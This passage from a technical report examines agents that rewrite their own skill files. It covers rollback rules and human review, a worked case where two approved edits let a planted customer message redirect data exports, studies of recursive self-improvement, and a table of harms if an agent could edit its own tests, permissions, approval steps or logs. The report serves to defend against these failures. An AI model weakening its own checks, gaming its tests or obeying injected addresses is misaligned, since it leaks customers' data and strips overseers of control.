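**It helps to decide in advance when to roll back.** *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper on the system from the library study, gives a specific rule: if the pass rate stays more than ten percentage points below its best for five rounds in a row, the system restores the skills from the best round and archives the failed version for study. Waiting makes sense because a single score on 40 test problems has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

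For a weekly job, though, five rounds take more than a month. That may be acceptable for a small loss of quality but not for a safety failure. The company with the export skill could use two conditions:

- If the agent sends data to an unapproved address even once, in a test or in real work, restore the last safe version immediately.
- If the success rate falls more than ten points below the original file's, repeat the tests the same day and restore the earlier version if the gap remains.

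### The cost of review

If a clear pull request takes ten minutes to review, reviewing one edit a week takes less than nine hours a year, which is a small burden compared with a week of leaked exports. But if a job proposes ten edits a day, reviewing them would take more than an hour and a half daily, and the reviewer would soon be tempted to approve them without reading them.

Careless approval can be worse than no review, because the edit is recorded as checked by a person and others may rely on that record. None of the studies above measures how carefully people read proposed edits to instruction files.

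The best remedy is to send reviewers fewer edits, using the limits and automatic checks described earlier. The team can also occasionally add a deliberately bad edit to the queue, blocked from going live. If a reviewer approves it, the team should slow the job down or improve how it presents edits.

Another model can help review edits, but it isn't a substitute for a careful person. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular GitHub projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When the prompt explicitly told it to check for danger, it refused 69.0% of the time, but still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects.

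Full review is worthwhile for most teams, since reviewing a file that needs only a few edits a year takes very little time. If a file needs many edits, the team should use reliable tests to approve changes to routine facts automatically and have reviewers check everything else.

### One approval and one rollback

The edit to rule 17 stays in quarantine for a week. On Monday 12 October, the job rereads the provider's release note, which still names *upload-v3*. An engineer checks the four items in the pull request, corrects the upload script's example in the same commit, and approves the change. The next export uses the new endpoint.

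Later that month, the company adds an improver like Warp's, which learns from staff comments. Some of the staff complain that the agent keeps asking about addresses it should recognise. On 2 November, the improver proposes a change to rule 21, and an engineer approves it:

*Treat any address in the customer's profile as known.*

Then staff complain that the profiles are out of date. On 16 November, another engineer approves a change to rule 26:

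*Before each export, update the customer's profile from their latest message.*

Both edits solve real problems and pass their tests. Neither changes rule 38, which tells the agent to ask before sending data to a new address, so the comparison of protected rules shows no change. The existing test for rule 38 also passes, because its new address comes from a member of staff rather than a customer's message.

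On 30 November, the monthly check includes a message, supposedly from a customer, that gives a new address for the next export. The agent asks for approval in all ten attempts with the original file. The two edits together have weakened rule 38 so much that, with the current file, the agent copies the address into the profile, treats it as known and sends the made-up records there in seven of ten attempts.

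This meets the first condition for a rollback. An engineer restores the old text of rule 26 and reruns the test, and the agent asks all ten times. The team then checks the 280 exports since 16 November for changed addresses, because restoring the file can't recall data already sent. It also records why it withdrew the edit, so that the improver doesn't propose it again after the next complaint.

The engineer doesn't restore the whole original file because that would bring back *upload-v2*, and exports would start failing when the provider closes it on 30 December.

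## Whether the improvements build on each other

In this report, an improvement is recursive if it makes the agent better at finding, writing or testing later edits. The company with the export skill has corrected an endpoint and withdrawn a bad rule, but neither change makes next Monday's update run better at any of these.

Replacing *upload-v2* with *upload-v3* only adds a useful fact. Telling the update job to read the provider's release notes before any blog would be a recursive improvement, because it could save time in every later run. A script that blocks an old endpoint in the test environment would be one too, because it makes the next endpoint change easier to test.

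### A simple model

Suppose the first round of updates raises the agent's pass rate by *g* points, and each later round gains *k* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds,

total gain = *g*(1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is exactly 1, the total is simply *g* × *n*. With a first gain of four points, ten rounds look like this:

| Round | Gain, *k* = 0.5 | Total, *k* = 0.5 | Gain, *k* = 1.1 | Total, *k* = 1.1 |
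|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 7.75 | 5.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 7.99 | 9.4 | 63.7 |

With *k* = 0.5, the total gain stays below eight points, however long the job runs. With *k* = 1.1, an agent that started at 30% would reach 93.7% after ten rounds and pass 100% in the eleventh. A score can't exceed 100%, so *k* must eventually fall if the set of tasks is fixed.

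The value of *k* doesn't show whether the improvements are recursive. An updater might find its most valuable fact last by luck, which would make *k* look high. It might also get better at its job while the remaining problems get harder even faster, which would keep *k* below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI research as a whole, separates the strength of the feedback from the rising difficulty of further progress and includes the delay before one improvement helps produce the next. That delay is long for a weekly job, so even with *k* = 1.1, the gain per round takes more than seven weeks to double.

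A better test of recursion compares two systems with the same starting point, one that can improve its updating procedure and one that can't.

### An agent that rewrote its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues made this comparison with a coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that a change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on coding tasks.

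The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each iteration, it picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code.

Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't change. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and a workflow for making several attempts and choosing the best one.

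When the original agent did all the editing, scores improved at first but soon levelled off. This is good evidence that the improvements built on each other, because the agents that had become better at coding were also better at improving their own code. But it may not apply to the export skill, because rewriting a coding agent is itself a coding task, whereas an agent that gets better at uploading files doesn't necessarily get better at reading release notes.

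An agent's current score may be a poor guide to how well its descendants will perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to modify based on how well all their descendants perform.

### MetaSkill-Evolve's two loops

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MetaSkill-Evolve*, apply a similar idea to skill files. Their system improves a skill in a fast loop and the instructions for improving it in a slower one. The fast loop starts with the skill's worst result on a batch of training tasks, then takes five steps:

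1. Diagnose the failure.
2. Retrieve lessons from similar attempts.
3. Decide how many edits to try.
4. Propose the edits.
5. Write them into the skill and check that the file changed.

Only edited skills that pass a strict validation gate can become starting points for further edits. Each of the five steps has its own instruction file, and together these files form the "meta-skill".

After every two rounds, the slow loop calculates the average gain from recent edits:

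*P* = average of (score after an edit − score before it)

It presents this figure, along with the recent diagnoses and results, as if it were a failed task. The same five-step process then rewrites all five instruction files. In the simple model, *P* would keep rising if *k* were above 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with Gemma-4 31B, whose weights stayed fixed. SealQA contains questions that require searching for information.

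| Version | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 31.8% | 29.2% | 92.3% |
| Fixed skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Fast loop only | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
| Both loops | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |

Adding the second level raised the score by 6.4 points on OfficeQA and 8.1 on SealQA. The ALFWorld scores correspond to 48 and 49 successes out of 52, so the gain there may come from a single task.

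Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the changing meta-skill, but the fast-loop version also could try only one edit per round and couldn't share lessons between branches of the search. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewriting the instructions.

The longer runs also give little sign of compounding, since more rounds didn't produce a better skill. The main OfficeQA result came from five rounds with two updates to the meta-skill. A run with six rounds and three updates scored 48.9%, the same as the fast loop alone. Runs that spread three updates over 12 and 24 rounds scored 41.4% and 39.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that infrequent updates leave the meta-skill out of date, so its later rewrites undo useful changes.

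### A cleaner test of the second level

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the two levels more clearly. Its agent first improves its own instructions for writing skills, using practice problems from several fields, and then follows the improved instructions to write skills for 83 SkillsBench tasks. With GPT-6 Luna, the pass rate was 45.5% without skills, 55.9% with skills written under the original instructions and 60.7% with skills written under the improved ones. With human-written skills, it was 56.4%.

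The improved procedure added 4.8 points, but the effect varied by field. Scores rose by 24.0 points in mathematics, which had only five tasks, and fell slightly in three of the eight fields.

The most useful edit changed how the agent judged other edits. The original instructions let it accept an edit that scored the same as the current skill, as long as the edit addressed a known failure. On a task about exporting parts of a 3D scene, the agent accepted two edits in a row while the same geometry check kept failing. It then rewrote the rule to require a test run showing progress on that failure. The average gain on the practice problems rose from 0.55 to 0.83, on a scale based on task rewards.

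The next version tied at 0.83, and two more attempts produced nothing that the agent preferred. The agent had then reached its limit of four versions. One large gain followed by a tie is too short a series to estimate *k*, but the gains don't appear to be growing.

The agent could also read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions, which gave it reliable evidence about what had gone wrong. A web-based update run would lack this advantage.

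### Sharing updates between users

More users can supply more evidence even if the updating procedure never changes. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users who shared a set of skills for six days. Their agents worked on tasks during the day, and at night a central agent grouped the logs by skill, looked for patterns and proposed edits. The system compared the old and new versions of each skill on relevant tasks, then sent accepted edits to every user.

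One user's failure may have an unusual cause, whereas several users running the same skill in different settings can show where it works and where it breaks. The largest improvements came quickly:

| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 24.0% | 32.0% |

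The system accepted six of ten proposals for new or revised skills over the first three nights and rejected all nine over the last three.

The later rises in search and safety are doubtful because each followed a night when the system retested the existing skills unchanged and got a higher score. Ma and colleagues credit the search gain to a series of improvements, but based on their nightly log, the second rise was more likely due to chance. Each daily score is also for the best skills found so far, so a decline can't appear in the table.

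Sharing also spreads mistakes. The same model, Qwen3-Max, did the tasks, wrote the edits and judged them, so a misunderstanding at one stage could go uncorrected at the others. If eight companies shared the export skill and each ran 20 exports a day, one bad rule could affect 160 exports before the next nightly check. By then, no agent would still be using the old rule to provide a comparison.

This risk follows from the design, but the SkillClaw experiment didn't measure it. A team can reduce it by giving each edit to one or two users first and leaving the others on the old version for a week, though useful corrections then also take longer to reach everyone. A fixed program should check the results where possible, because a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistake.

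### Why gains might grow or shrink

The best argument for compounding is that some edits improve every later decision. Two examples are Tao and colleagues' stricter rule for accepting edits and the Darwin Gödel Machine's better editing tools. A team with many skills could benefit from one such improvement hundreds of times.

But Tao and colleagues acknowledge that while the model stays fixed, their gains can't go beyond what a skill can express. A better model may raise that limit, but that gain wouldn't come from the update job.

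Testing sets another limit, because as gains shrink, the team soon can't tell an improvement from luck. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a four-point gain from a pass rate near 50% takes about 2,500 tasks with each instruction file. A two-point gain takes 10,000, and a one-point gain takes 40,000. This problem can arise early, since new best scores in Liu and colleagues' runs became rarer after the first four rounds.

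Web search can keep supplying facts that the model doesn't know, such as the name *upload-v3*, but learning one doesn't make the agent better at finding or testing the next. The supply also depends on what other people publish. Many updates only keep the skill working. Replacing a closed endpoint, for example, restores exports that would otherwise fail.

The agent could learn from a web page how to test its edits better, which would be a recursive improvement. No study above shows a series of such discoveries, each making the next one larger. The evidence is stronger for one or two useful changes to the procedure, followed by smaller gains.

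### Feedback loops in AI research

AI research as a whole can compound in more ways, because AI systems can help build better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this could produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. Acceleration requires

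return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the first term at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

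Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the real effect may be even further below the threshold.

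As of September 2026, they judge that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. They don't rule out such an acceleration in the near future. The estimate is uncertain because AI companies publish little of the necessary data.

Their threshold is also stricter than *k* > 1. A constant *k* of 1.1 eventually gives steady percentage growth, which is their borderline case. Growth accelerates in their sense only if *k* keeps rising.

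None of these numbers measures a skill file. The research loop includes new models, experiments and investment, while the export skill's update job changes only text. But Cunningham and colleagues also argue that if AI speeds up only part of a process, the rest becomes a bottleneck. That applies to the update job too, because an agent that drafts edits ten times faster still has to wait for the tests, the week-long quarantine and a person's approval.

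### Control over the updating procedure

A reviewer can judge a new endpoint on its own because it doesn't change the procedure for checking later edits. An edit to that procedure, however, also affects future changes.

Suppose after twelve weeks the updating agent proposes dropping the quarantine because rereading the source page has never changed a decision. The export skill would still pass all its tests, but every later edit would lose its protection against hostile comments that the site's owner removes within a few days.

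Editing the tests is even more dangerous, because a higher score might then mean only that the tests had become easier. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest. For an update job, that part should include:

| Part outside the agent's control | What could happen if the agent could edit it |
|---|---|
| Tests, expected answers and scoring program | It could raise the score without improving the work |
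| Adoption rule and limit on attempts | It could retry a useless edit until it passed by luck |
| Permissions and approved sources | It could give itself access to customers' data or unsafe pages |
| Schedule and budget | It could run more often or for longer than the team intended |
| Approval process and protected rules | It could remove the need to ask a person |
| Logs, saved versions and stop command | It could prevent the team from finding or reversing a mistake |

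The harness should enforce these limits too, by giving the updating agent an account that can't write to these files. Protecting only the scoring isn't enough. In Skill∞, for instance, the agent can't change the scoring, but the meta-skill contains the criteria for reviewing edits. A separate reviewer applies the current criteria to each proposed version of the meta-skill and checks that it still includes a review. The criteria could still weaken over several small changes, because the reviewer judges each change by criteria that earlier changes may have already loosened.

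The agent can safely propose changes to its search terms, the order in which it reads approved sources or the way it records past mistakes. A person should compare the old and new procedures on past cases before approving these changes. A set of twenty cases might include real endpoint changes, weeks when nothing changed and pages with hostile comments, and in many of them the right result would be no edit.

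This kind of test takes many agent runs. If ten of the 20 cases led to an edit and each edit needed the earlier 66-run test plan, testing one version of the procedure would take 660 runs, and comparing two versions would take 1,320. That could be worthwhile for a procedure that maintains hundreds of skills. But the export skill's endpoint changes perhaps twice a year, so an engineer can correct the update job's instructions by hand when a run goes wrong.
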